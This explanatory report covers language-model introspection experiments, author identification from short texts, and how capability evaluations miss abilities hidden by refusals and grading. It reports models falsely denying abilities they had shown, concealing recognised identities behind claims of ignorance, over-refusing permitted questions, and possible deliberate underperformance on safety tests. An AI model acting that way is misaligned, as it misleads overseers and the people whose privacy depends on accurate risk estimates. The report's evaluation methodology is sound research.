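In Lindsey's experiment the injection continues while the model answers, so the concept may affect the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ruled this out for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, whose text was fixed in advance, and stopped the injection before asking the question. Any detection had to rely on traces left in the model's stored activations for the earlier text.

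When researchers simply asked the model, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. By any ordinary test, the model could not do the task. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, along with a summary of Lindsey's findings, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

Other results complicate the explanation that the document raises accuracy by convincing the model that introspection is possible. When the question asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% after meaningless filler text. (Accuracy here is the average of the true positive rate and the rate of correct "no" answers, so guessing gives 50%.) In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. One hypothesis is that mentioning a model's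 internals triggers a trained denial, which vaguer wording avoids. But the vaguer question may also be easier to answer without any knowledge of the injection, because the concept is still active.

The researchers also read each intermediate layer as if it were the last, which shows the answer the model would give if processing stopped there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports a similar drop in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even on trials where these models answered "no", the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as on trials without an injection.

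The reason the signal fades is unknown. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, none of which they tested. Feedback from judges may have penalised claims to unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the text the base model learned from, or the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unlike anything in its training. The Gemma experiments support the idea that post-training is responsible, but they used a different model and didn't show that the same mechanism is at work.

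### Whether to call it introspection

Some apparent detection of injections is only a tendency to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a study of small models, found that an injection in Llama-3.1-8B raised the probability of "yes" just as much for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, as for questions about the injection. It concludes that this general shift accounts for the whole effect in that model, though larger models may behave differently.

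Lederman and Mahowald used stranger control questions on Qwen3-235B. At one setting, the injected model reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. But at the layers where these false claims were least common, it still reported its own injections more often than it answered yes to any control question. The model therefore does detect some injections, but fewer than the raw rates suggest.

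When Qwen misidentified the concept researchers had injected, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the concept was. If it could partly perceive the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then makes up what it was, as people sometimes do when they explain their own behaviour. On this view, it names the right concept only because the injection makes that word more likely. However, when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was asked to choose from a shuffled list of nine concepts, it picked out several far more often than chance, though it never identified cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that this shows that information about the concept persists in the model, not that the model recognises the concept as injected.

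*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) most directly challenges the name "introspection". Earlier experiments asked models only to distinguish an injection from no injection. This study added a third option, that someone had tampered with the text of the prompt, and the models could not reliably distinguish that from tampering with their activations. A general sensitivity to irregularities would explain such results without any special access to internal states. Lindsey did find that Claude models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over the same words, so they kept text and injection separate to some extent. But that test didn't ask them which kind of interference had occurred, and the two studies used different models.

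Part of the disagreement is over how to define introspection. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to come from an internal process rather than from the model's own earlier words. He also requires the model to represent the fact that it is in that state, not just be in it, but says his experiments do not demonstrate this directly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel consider something like this last requirement essential. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use "introspection" in a weaker sense and offer "intervention reporting" as a plainer description of what they measured.

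The plainer description is enough for finding hidden abilities. If a model answers "no" while its later layers still distinguish injected from untouched text, it has an ability that it is not reporting, even if it can only detect odd activity. The name matters more when people want to rely on a model's reports about its other internal states. When Opus 4.1 correctly detected an injected concept, it often added that the thought felt intense or out of place. Lindsey could verify the detection and the concept, but none of those added details.

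## Recognising an author from a short text

Some language models can name the person who wrote a short, unsigned passage, even an unpublished one. Enthusiasts call this *truesight*. Few people would think to test an assistant for this ability, and how readily models display it has changed between versions of the same product. In April 2026, several people reported that Claude Opus 4.7 could name them from a few paragraphs of their writing. Opus 4.8 followed in May, and users found that it often declined to try and usually failed when it tried. Their reports don't establish whether the newer model had lost the ability or only stopped showing it.

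### Why predicting text teaches it

No developer has to train a model to recognise authors. An essay called *Truesight* argues that in real text the strongest clue to the next word is who is writing, since an economist and a schoolchild will finish the same sentence differently. If *a* stands for a possible author, the best prediction is

p(next word | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) · p(next word | text, a).

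The first factor in each term of the sum is a guess about the author, and the second is a prediction of what that author would write next. A model does not have to compute this sum, but it predicts better if it behaves roughly as though it did, so training rewards good guesses about the author. Web pages also tend to print the author's name beside the text, so the model has to predict the name too.

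If this account is right, base models should already have this ability, and it should work best on authors who have published a lot under one name.

### A measurement in nats

The early reports were about the base version of GPT-4, which few outsiders could use. The pseudonymous writer janus tested it on two comments about the same blog post, one by the essayist Gwern Branwen and one by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. janus added only the words "comment by" after each comment and read off the probabilities of the next token. The model assigned a probability of about 92% to Gwern's name after his comment and about 6% to "Beth" after hers.

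Six per cent looks like a failure, but after Gwern's comment the same name had a probability of only about 1 in 18,000. The usual way to express such a rise is as a difference between natural logarithms:

ln p("Beth" | Barnes's comment) − ln p("Beth" | Gwern's comment) ≈ 7.0.

The unit is the *nat*. Each nat multiplies a probability by *e*, about 2.72, so seven nats multiply it by e⁷, or roughly 1,100.

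Barnes was not the model's first guess, so a tester who only marked that guess right or wrong would have recorded no ability. The log-probability shows that her comment had made her name much more probable. The same method found traces of the ability in davinci-002, a weaker base model. Its probabilities for both names were tiny, but each name was still about four times as probable after its owner's comment as after the other person's. The probability of the right name was about 66 times as high in the GPT-4 base model as in davinci-002 for Gwern, and 576 times as high for Barnes. An ability can evidently improve a great deal before it produces a correct first guess.

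The demonstration used two comments, so the fourfold shift could be due to chance. The subject matter of each comment may have helped identify the author as much as its style did. Gwern was also an easy case, having posted more than 11,000 comments on the forum.

Post-training did not hide GPT-4's ability to recognise Gwern. Another user got his name from the finished model in ten out of ten tries. Post-training could more easily hide a result like Barnes's 6%, because an assistant that names an author only when its confidence is fairly high would still name Gwern but not Barnes.

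### The reports on Opus 4.7

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) made the ability widely known in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She pasted 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series into Claude Opus 4.7, and it named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished work* (2026) dates her first public post about it to 17 April.

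The topic of a political column narrows down the possible authors, so Piper tried other kinds of writing. Opus 4.7 named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years before. ChatGPT also identified her from the review and the essay. A week earlier, Opus 4.6 had attributed the review to someone else. To rule out leaks from her account, she worked in a private mode without stored memories, had a friend repeat the tests on his own computer, and ran them through the API, the direct connection that programmers use. The results were the same.

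The model could not name her friends who had published little, but it did name other people in the same social circle, which suggests that it recognised the group's shared writing habits. Its reasons for its correct answers were often nonsense, and she thinks it made them up afterwards.

One of Piper's readers proposed a less impressive explanation. Piper was already known for asking models to guess authors, so a model trained on text about this might name her whenever somebody set the puzzle. Another reader at first got the wrong names, which he traced to a list of favourite writers in his account settings. After he deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

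Results varied for other writers. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude recognised from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel and from a shorter part of a eulogy. One prolific blogger found that Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini all named him from three unpublished passages, but none recognised him from his 2003 college application drafts. Another writer had four successes and four failures, and thought the subject matter explained the successes.

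The most surprising success involved a much less prolific writer, Patrick Stevens. In *Claude knows who you are*, he describes giving Opus 4.7 two new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had published almost nothing about. The model reliably named him, even though it said it knew nothing about him when he asked in a separate chat. His leading prompt told the model that it had identified him before and that another copy of Claude had just done so. This introduction alone did not get the model to name him, which is some evidence that the paragraphs mattered, but he does not report trying it with someone else's paragraphs.

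In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi reports that the model named him about half the time on one fixed prompt. The task became trivial when he gave the model a list of about 20 Finns to choose from.

### What changed in Opus 4.8

Stevens tried again when Opus 4.8 came out, using prompts as close as he could make them to those that had worked. The new model refused much more often, and when it did guess, it never named him. He also noted that Opus 4.7 had been inconsistent, and that other people who used it to try to identify him had very different success rates.

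Other users partly agreed. One had to persuade Opus 4.8 over four turns before it would guess who wrote an essay, and its first 20 suggestions did not include the author. Opus 4.7 named him immediately from the same prompt. However, Opus 4.8 had earlier recognised the same author from 500 words of a forthcoming post, after he had removed the most obvious clues. A third user saw a decline in recognition on a small set of passages, most of them his own.

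According to one user's paraphrase, the model refused on the grounds that it was incapable of the task, not because of privacy, and replied that anyone who thought earlier versions could do it was either fooling themselves or trying to manipulate it. This reads like a trained denial of the kind discussed in the previous section, and it was wrong about what Opus 4.7 could do.

### A controlled study of later models

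The first large test came in November. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave five newer assistants one text at a time and asked them to name its author without web access or a list of candidates. The study's best material was 15,136 peer reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers. Only the conference's former programme co-chair, one of the study's authors, handled the reviews.

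Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%. Picking one of the 3,342 reviewers at random would be right about once in 3,300 tries. On 1,258 new Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% and Opus 5.5 for 17%.

Subject matter explains part of this success. For 34 recent research papers, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked it to name two people who worked on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked for the author. In a set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work but only 17% of the others. Style matters too. When another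 model reworded a smaller set of private reviews to disguise the style while keeping the content, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%.

The models did best on people whose writing they had probably been trained on, as the argument from text prediction implies. The researchers asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified about 60% of the texts by writers they rated 3 and 1% to 4% of those by writers they rated 0. Cases like Stevens's, in which a model names somebody it reports being unfamiliar with, are therefore possible but unusual.

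Longer reasoning also helped, mostly when the model was only slightly familiar with the author. The table shows the percentage of Reddit comments each model attributed correctly at its lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings.

| Model's familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, lowest | Fable 5.2, highest | Opus 5.5, lowest | Opus 5.5, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
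| A little | 8.0 | 38.2 | 11.2 | 33.6 |
| Moderate | 69.7 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 76.0 |
| Very familiar | 88.1 | 89.0 | 76.0 | 87.8 |

Fable 5.2's second row rests on only 19 accounts, so its exact figures may be unreliable. Still, a quick test would have missed most of the model's ability to recognise such people. Barnes's 6% may likewise reflect a faint recognition that a single quick guess does not reveal.

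The study also found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer far more often through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than through the API. Given the same 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323, about a quarter, through Claude Code and for 14 through the API. The model has the same name in both places, so the instructions or safeguards around it probably account for the gap. A comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to use the same route for both.

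Desai and colleagues compared author-naming in five models, all of them finished assistants, and included neither of those versions. Their results show that the ability was strong in Claude models four months after Opus 4.8, but not what Opus 4.8 could do.

### Four explanations for the drop

Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 not to identify people. One user of recent Claude models found their failures suspicious because the reasoning kept returning to the right profession or employer before the model gave up. Similarly, when people asked Fable 5, released in June, about their own names, it sometimes identified them in its written reasoning and then answered that it didn't know them. But Opus 5.5 refused under 2% of requests in the November study, which is odd if Anthropic had decided to suppress the ability permanently.

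A second possibility is that Anthropic trained the model against overconfident guesses in general, and naming an author from a paragraph is a very risky guess. This fits Opus 4.8's over-cautious abstentions on the stereotype benchmark, as well as the behaviour of later models. When Fable 5.2 named no one in writing, it mostly cited insufficient evidence, and only 50 of 162 such answers mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. On public texts, its stated confidence averaged 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. The prompt in that study asked for a best answer even when the model was unsure, which may be why the model answered so often. Caution alone does not explain why Opus 4.8 guessed wrongly when Stevens got it to guess, unless caution also makes the model search less thoroughly.

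The ability may also have really declined. A few users pointed to lower scores on other tests, such as one in which the model runs a simulated business. A broad decline is unlikely, because Opus 4.8 beat its predecessor on nearly all of Anthropic's own capability tests. A narrow decline is more plausible, since training the newer model on less human writing with names attached, or on more machine-written text, could have made it worse at recognising authors while its other abilities improved.

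Finally, chance and selective posting may account for most of the difference in results. If a model names an author half the time, as Opus 4.7 did for Järviniemi, it will fail five times in a row about 3% of the time. If the true rate is one in five, that rises to 33%. People who get startling results are also more likely to post them. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, it was right every time on 25% and wrong every time on 63%. On the remaining 12%, a single try could have gone either way.

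### A test that could tell them apart

A better test would give both versions the same unpublished passages by many authors. A program would send fixed prompts, so that nobody who knew the answer could coax the model or give it hints. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 30% one with reasonable certainty would take about 90 passages per version.

Some questions should be *forced choices*, in which the model must pick from a list of names. With 20 names, guessing is right 5% of the time. A high score would show that the model can still tell the authors apart, but not that it could name them unaided, which is harder. A score well below 5% would be even stronger evidence, since a model can consistently avoid the right name only if it recognises the author. Guessing on 100 such questions would get every one wrong only 0.6% of the time.

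The test also needs decoy passages by other people on similar subjects. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) uses a similar design, with half of the articles coming from authors unrelated to the targets. If a model names Piper as the author of both her own drafts and a stranger's, its correct answers come from knowing that she sets such tests rather than from recognising her style.

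The last part is a comparison with the base model, using the name's log-probability as janus did. The table lists each explanation's predictions for Opus 4.8.

| Explanation | Forced choice | Decoy passages | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suppression | Well above chance, or clearly below it if the model avoids the right name | The right name is more probable on the author's own text than on decoys, even if the model rarely gives it | Recognises authors well |
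| Training against overconfident guesses | Well above chance | Few false namings, and sure cases survive while doubtful ones disappear | Recognises authors well |
| Real decline | Lower than for Opus 4.7 | Own texts and decoys are harder to tell apart | Weak if the model never learned the skill, strong if post-training damaged it |
| Chance | Same as for Opus 4.7 | Same as for Opus 4.7 | No relevant difference |

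The first two rows are hard to tell apart using authorship questions alone. Suppression for privacy should affect questions about people, especially private people. General caution should appear equally when the model guesses the date of an old letter or the source of an unlabelled recipe, and it should lessen when the prompt says that wrong guesses have no consequences.

Outsiders can run everything except the last column, because Anthropic does not release its base models. They could run the whole test on open models, and one user suggested using it to compare DeepSeek's base and finished versions.

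The present evidence is strongest for a change in willingness, since several people met the refusals and the same model was over-cautious elsewhere. The evidence for a loss of accuracy comes from only a handful of authors, and the one success on 500 words shows that the model had not lost the ability entirely. We can't tell from these reports how much of it remained.

### Who gains and who loses from suppression

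There are good reasons for a model not to share such guesses. Desai and colleagues list whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse among those whose safety may depend on anonymity, along with peer reviewers who reject the work of people who could retaliate. Piper expects that employers will soon be able to paste an anonymous workplace review into a model and learn who wrote it. Writers can do little to protect themselves. Deleting old posts does not remove them from the weights of existing models, and rewording helps least for the best-known authors. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 32 out of 34 stories by people it rated very familiar, and still named an average of 27.5 after another model had reworded the stories.

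Refusals would stop casual attempts to identify an author, though a determined user could probably persuade the model to answer. They would also leave a hostile official unsure whether a name extracted by an elaborate prompt was right, since there is usually no easy way to check.

Refusals and deliberately bad guesses can mislead people who need to know how easily a model could identify an author. A conference that promises its reviewers anonymity, or a writer deciding whether to keep a pseudonymous account, would naturally test the current models. If those models refuse or guess badly on purpose, the result will be reassuring, but the next version may overturn it. A false denial is worse than an open refusal, because a writer who is told the task is impossible has no reason to take precautions. False denials could also spoil the easiest warning available, which is the model's own rating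 of how familiar it is with a username. When the November study compared a Reddit user whose comments Opus 5.5 could identify with one whose comments it could not, the model had rated the first as more familiar 89% of the time. A model trained to deny knowing people would give everyone a low rating.

Developers are better placed than the public to measure abilities that refusals hide. Many keep a *helpful-only model*, a version for internal testing that they have not trained to refuse. Anthropic could run the authorship test on such a version and on the base model, with writers who had agreed to take part, and publish only the overall rates. People would then know how easily they could be identified, but nobody would gain a tool for finding a particular author. However, someone at the company must first think to test for the ability, and this one became publicly known because users tried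 things that no standard test covered.

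## How evaluations miss or understate hidden capabilities

In a standard test of a language model, someone chooses a task, writes a prompt, collects the model's answers, grades them and publishes a conclusion. Post-training can lower the result at each step.

### Abilities nobody thought to test

Evaluations miss abilities that they don't test. Apollo Research (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, argued that the available tests were too few and too weak to reliably identify what existing models could do, and called for more resources to develop and run better ones. Arun Jose argued the same year that most tests check a finished assistant on tasks specified in advance, so even a large and careful set will miss abilities that nobody thought to specify.

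Jose's examples come from the base version of GPT-4. When Eric Drexler, who writes about nanotechnology and AI, used it to help with a draft, the character it was playing kept insisting that Drexler was the author. A programmer gave it two paragraphs of an unfinished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to the online folder holding her draft, with her name in it. Jose sees both as cases of a broader ability to infer things about whoever wrote the prompt, including their personality and intentions.

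This ability appears most readily when a model continues the user's own text, which standard tests rarely require. Training assistants not to invent facts also makes them reluctant to offer bold guesses, including correct ones. Jose reports that GPT-4 often refused to answer questions, saying they were too speculative, even when it had the answer.

Jose considers the objection that tests should focus on more dangerous abilities, such as breaking into accounts or phishing (deceiving people into giving away information). He replies that there is more than one way to do a dangerous task. A phishing test might check whether a model can build a fake identity and a convincing website. A model could instead study the target's online traces, infer the name of a private second account and use it to win trust. He thinks existing methods could measure this ability well once somebody noticed it.

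Another objection is that the examples are unimpressive, since a text predictor ought to be good at guessing who wrote a text. Jose accepts that guessing authors would not by itself help an AI system much to seize control. However, the examples surprised many people he spoke to who had thought about what models can do, so an ability that looks obvious afterwards may be one that nobody predicted. This matters to him because he values tests mainly for forecasting what later models will do, and those models may have abilities unlike any seen so far. He compares open-ended exploration to Jane Goodall's years of watching wild chimpanzees, in which she gave up experimental control to observe far more.

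*Twitter thread on AI safety evals* takes nearly the opposite view and recommends testing for clearly worrying abilities such as hacking and deception. It argues that a safety test should mark the point at which people will act, and that few people would act because a model had guessed an author. The two views differ partly because the tests are meant for different purposes. The thread also favours tests that measure improvement over a wide range instead of setting a single pass mark, which would help with Jose's forecasting too.

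Users discovered the author-recognition ability, which supports Jose's account of how abilities come to light, but measuring it took a controlled study. Developers therefore need exploration as well as fixed tests. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, includes both in its outline of a developer's safety framework.

### The form of the question

The format of a task can change what a model appears to know. *Current LLM evaluations do not sufficiently measure all we need*, from the National University of Singapore, describes a model that could pick the one true statement out of four. When the researchers presented the statements separately and asked whether each was true or false, the model often called the false ones true. Its answers about these statements matched its multiple-choice answers only 51% of the time. Training that rewards a model for agreeing could produce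 this error, but the finding doesn't identify the cause.

Working conditions designed for people can also limit a model's performance. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants. A test that allowed only as many checks as the humans made would remove part of the agents' method and might understate their capabilities.

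### The arithmetic of refusals

Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and gets 80% of the other 65 right. It has 52 correct answers, so a test that counts refusals as errors gives it 52%. If it would have got all the refused questions wrong, 52% is also its accuracy without refusals. If it would have got them all right, that accuracy is 87%. In general, if *r* is the share of questions refused and *q* the accuracy on the rest,

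(1 − r)·q ≤ accuracy without refusals ≤ (1 − r)·q + r.

The interval is as wide as the refusal rate, however well the model does on the questions it answers. This assumes that removing the refusals leaves the model's other answers unchanged. If testers get answers to 25 of the 35 refused questions another way, and 15 are right, the interval shrinks to 67–77%.

Some testers leave out the refused questions, which gives a score of 80% here. That is a fair estimate only if the refused questions are about as hard as the others, but models tend to refuse by subject. If all 35 refused questions concern dangerous viruses and the other 65 are general biology, the 80% doesn't measure how much the model knows about dangerous viruses. Leaving out refusals can also distort a comparison, and may have done so in the warmth study.

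Counting refusals as errors can also distort comparisons between models. A second model that refuses nothing and scores 60% would rank above the first, even though the first model's accuracy without refusals might be as much as 27 points higher.

In a long task, a single refusal can end the attempt. A model that could do all 20 steps, but had a 3% chance of refusing at each, would finish about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). The other 46% of attempts would look like failures of skill to anyone who saw only the final score.

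All of this depends on testers recognising refusals. If Claude Opus 4.8's "cannot be determined" replies on the stereotype benchmark count as refusals, its accuracy without them lies between 72% and 99%. A tester who counted them as mistakes would report 72% and see no reason to investigate.

### Correct answers marked wrong

An evaluation can mark down a correct answer that its designers didn't expect. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's announcement of that model. In a customer-service test, a passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline doesn't allow. The expected response is a refusal. Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flights, which Anthropic considers legitimate.

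A grading error can make a more capable model score below a less capable one. Claude Opus 4.8's system card reports a test of whether models could design DNA fragments that would pass the screening used by gene-synthesis companies. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, succeeded for none. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's score mostly to the grading script, which it says wrongly penalised a reasonable approach.

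The explanation is plausible, but it also supports Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.8 posed no more risk than Mythos Preview, and the card contains no corrected score. Anthropic does not rely on this test to decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. If Anthropic had tested only Mythos Preview, the score of zero might have looked like a lack of ability.

### Model graders and predictable text

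When a task has no answer key, testers often have another language model grade the answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini review evidence that such graders favour familiar text. Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges scored text higher than human raters did when the judge could easily predict it. Tutone and colleagues found that a judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to the unpredictability of human stories. An unfamiliar answer could therefore be overlooked both because the tuned model rarely gives it and because the grader underrates it.

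These studies examined finished models, so they couldn't show whether post-training causes the preference. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by using each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr as a judge. Each judge saw 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Base models cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers ended the prompt just before the verdict and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then fitted

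probability of choosing story x = a + b · (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c · (difference in log length),

where surprise is the average negative log probability per token. A negative *b* means that the judge prefers the more predictable story. The table gives *b* when the question was which story is better.

| Judge's training stage | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
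| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| After DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| After final reinforcement learning | −0.069 | no such stage |

The OLMo-2 base model was slightly more likely to choose the more predictable story, by 2.3 percentage points on a typical pair. Post-training hardly increased this preference, and it shifted Zephyr slightly the other way. Given the uncertainty, the increase could be as large as 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the most unequal pairs. In these two model families, post-training made the writing more predictable but barely changed the models' preferences as judges. Any familiarity bias may come largely from pretraining.

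Larger models may grade differently from these small ones. The study also couldn't hold quality constant, and strange text sometimes deserves a lower score. When the researchers made Zephyr's sampling more random to get less predictable stories, some of the stories contained contradictions, including one in which a river was both on a map and missing from it. When the two researchers read eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six.

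Training affected the judges more in other ways. When asked which story was more *creative*, both base models usually preferred a real story to the same words in random order, but no trained judge did so reliably. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Training also strengthened the preference for longer stories in both families on this question. When asked which story was *better*, Zephyr leaned further towards long stories after training, and OLMo-2 further towards short ones.

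### Correcting rankings for length and formatting

Public rankings built on votes between two answers have a similar problem with length and layout. The usual correction adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γ·d))).

Here *s* is a model's score, *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, such as in length or number of headings, and γ measures how much voters respond to that difference. The ranking's operators estimate all of these from the votes, then rank the models by *s* alone, as if the answers had matched in style. LMArena, a large public ranking, corrects for length and for formatting such as headings, bold text and lists.

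Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, so the sum in the formula is about 0.58. If A's longer answers account for 0.40 of that, the remaining 0.18 corresponds to a win rate of only 54%.

Such a correction can go too far, because some answers are longer for good reasons. It is also unreliable when style closely tracks which model wrote the answer. Nik Khah and Bahreini had a problem of this kind when they added training stage to their formula for the "creative" question. Stage and predictability were so closely related that the trained OLMo-2 judges' slopes changed from negative to positive, and the researchers drew no conclusion about direction. Adjusting for headings or length also doesn't correct for unfamiliar wording or an unusual method.

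### When a low score matters for safety

Success is stronger evidence than failure, so a capability score is usually a lower bound on what the model could do with better elicitation. But a score can also overstate the model's ability. The NUS article warns that popular tests are public and have probably entered the training data, so a high score may reflect memorization. Lenient grading can also inflate a score, and real work may be harder than the test.

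When a developer compares a score with a safety threshold, better elicitation could overturn a finding that a model is below the threshold, but not a finding that the model has reached it. OpenAI (2026) announced a finding of the second kind in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which it said was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability.

Claude Opus 4.8 fell just short of such a threshold on one task. Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 on one and 0.89 on the other. It would have passed 0.80 on the first if it had recovered about one in eight of the marks it lost. The shortfall had no practical effect, because Anthropic treated the model as possibly able to give significant help with known biological weapons and applied strong safeguards anyway. It would have mattered if Anthropic had used a score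 below 0.80 to justify weaker safeguards.

Redwood Research wants an upper bound on a model's ability, and accepts imperfect elicitation if a safety margin covers the shortfall. With a margin of 0.05, for example, a developer would treat a score of 0.77 as 0.82. The margin is hard to choose because it should equal the amount of ability that the test failed to reveal.

### Testing without the refusals

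The most direct way to stop refusals from lowering a score is to test a helpful-only model. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports using one to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version was well below the ability needed, and the fully trained model refused. A model that refuses everything scores zero, but by the interval above, its real ability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Only the helpful-only result therefore shows that Opus 5's ability is low.

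Anthropic tested Opus 4.8's cybersecurity capabilities with and without safeguards. Without safeguards, the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most tests, but with them the two performed about equally, so the safeguarded scores alone would have hidden an improvement. Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic reports results for the final version with safeguards by default, and it mentions no other version in its account of the virology tasks.

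Anthropic also searches its test records for refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of one check, in which another Claude model read 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests, looking for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. This helps catch open refusals, but it is hard to tell from a transcript that a model had a better answer and gave an ordinary one.

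Practice varies among developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies had reported by November 2025.

| Developer and model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extra computation, tools, improved prompts and, for weapons-related tests, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts, tools and helpful-only versions, without stating which tests used the last |
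| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tools, supporting software, improved prompts and up to 50 attempts |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

The last five may have done work they didn't report, but a reader who sees a low score from one of them can't tell how hard anyone tried to raise it.

Some causes of failure remain even when evaluators test a helpful-only model. Redwood Research explains that training a model to be helpful removes a reluctance that shows up during the training, so it helps to include some dangerous tasks. A reluctance that appears only on a few tasks outside the training may survive. Models may also imitate how a person would do a task even when they have a better method. A helpful-only model may also have been trained, like the released one, to give readable, familiar or friendly answers. If so, it can stop refusing and still not show correct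 answers that the style training made rare.

### What the European code requires

The European Union has made elicitation part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its chairs expected there to be 5 to 15 such providers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for such models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

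The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model's capabilities. Signatories must match at least the skill of likely misusers, as well as the tools and supporting software that users are expected to have. Their evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. The teams also need the resources to find and fix refusals that might "lead to artificially lowered capability estimates".

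Testers can match the skill of some misusers better than others. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. If that team can't get dangerous help from a model, that is meaningful evidence that lone terrorists couldn't either. But no team can represent every researcher who might improve a model after its developer publishes the weights. If the weights stay secure, the developer can at least repeat the tests as elicitation methods improve.

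Underestimating a model's capabilities could also affect who tests it. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this for a model that is similarly safe to one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. Frequent refusals could lower a stronger model's scores enough to meet that condition. The duty to elicit capabilities properly and a required safety margin protect the exemption from this kind of misuse.

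### The case for testing the released model

Most people will never use a helpful-only model. A hospital choosing an assistant for its staff needs to know that the model refuses 35% of their questions, and the 52% score is a better measure of what the staff would get than an estimate of how the model might score without refusals. Similarly, in assessments of harm from ordinary use, a high score from a version without safeguards exaggerates what users can obtain if the safeguards work. The two versions were also trained differently, so they may differ in more than their refusals, and a result for one may not apply to the other.

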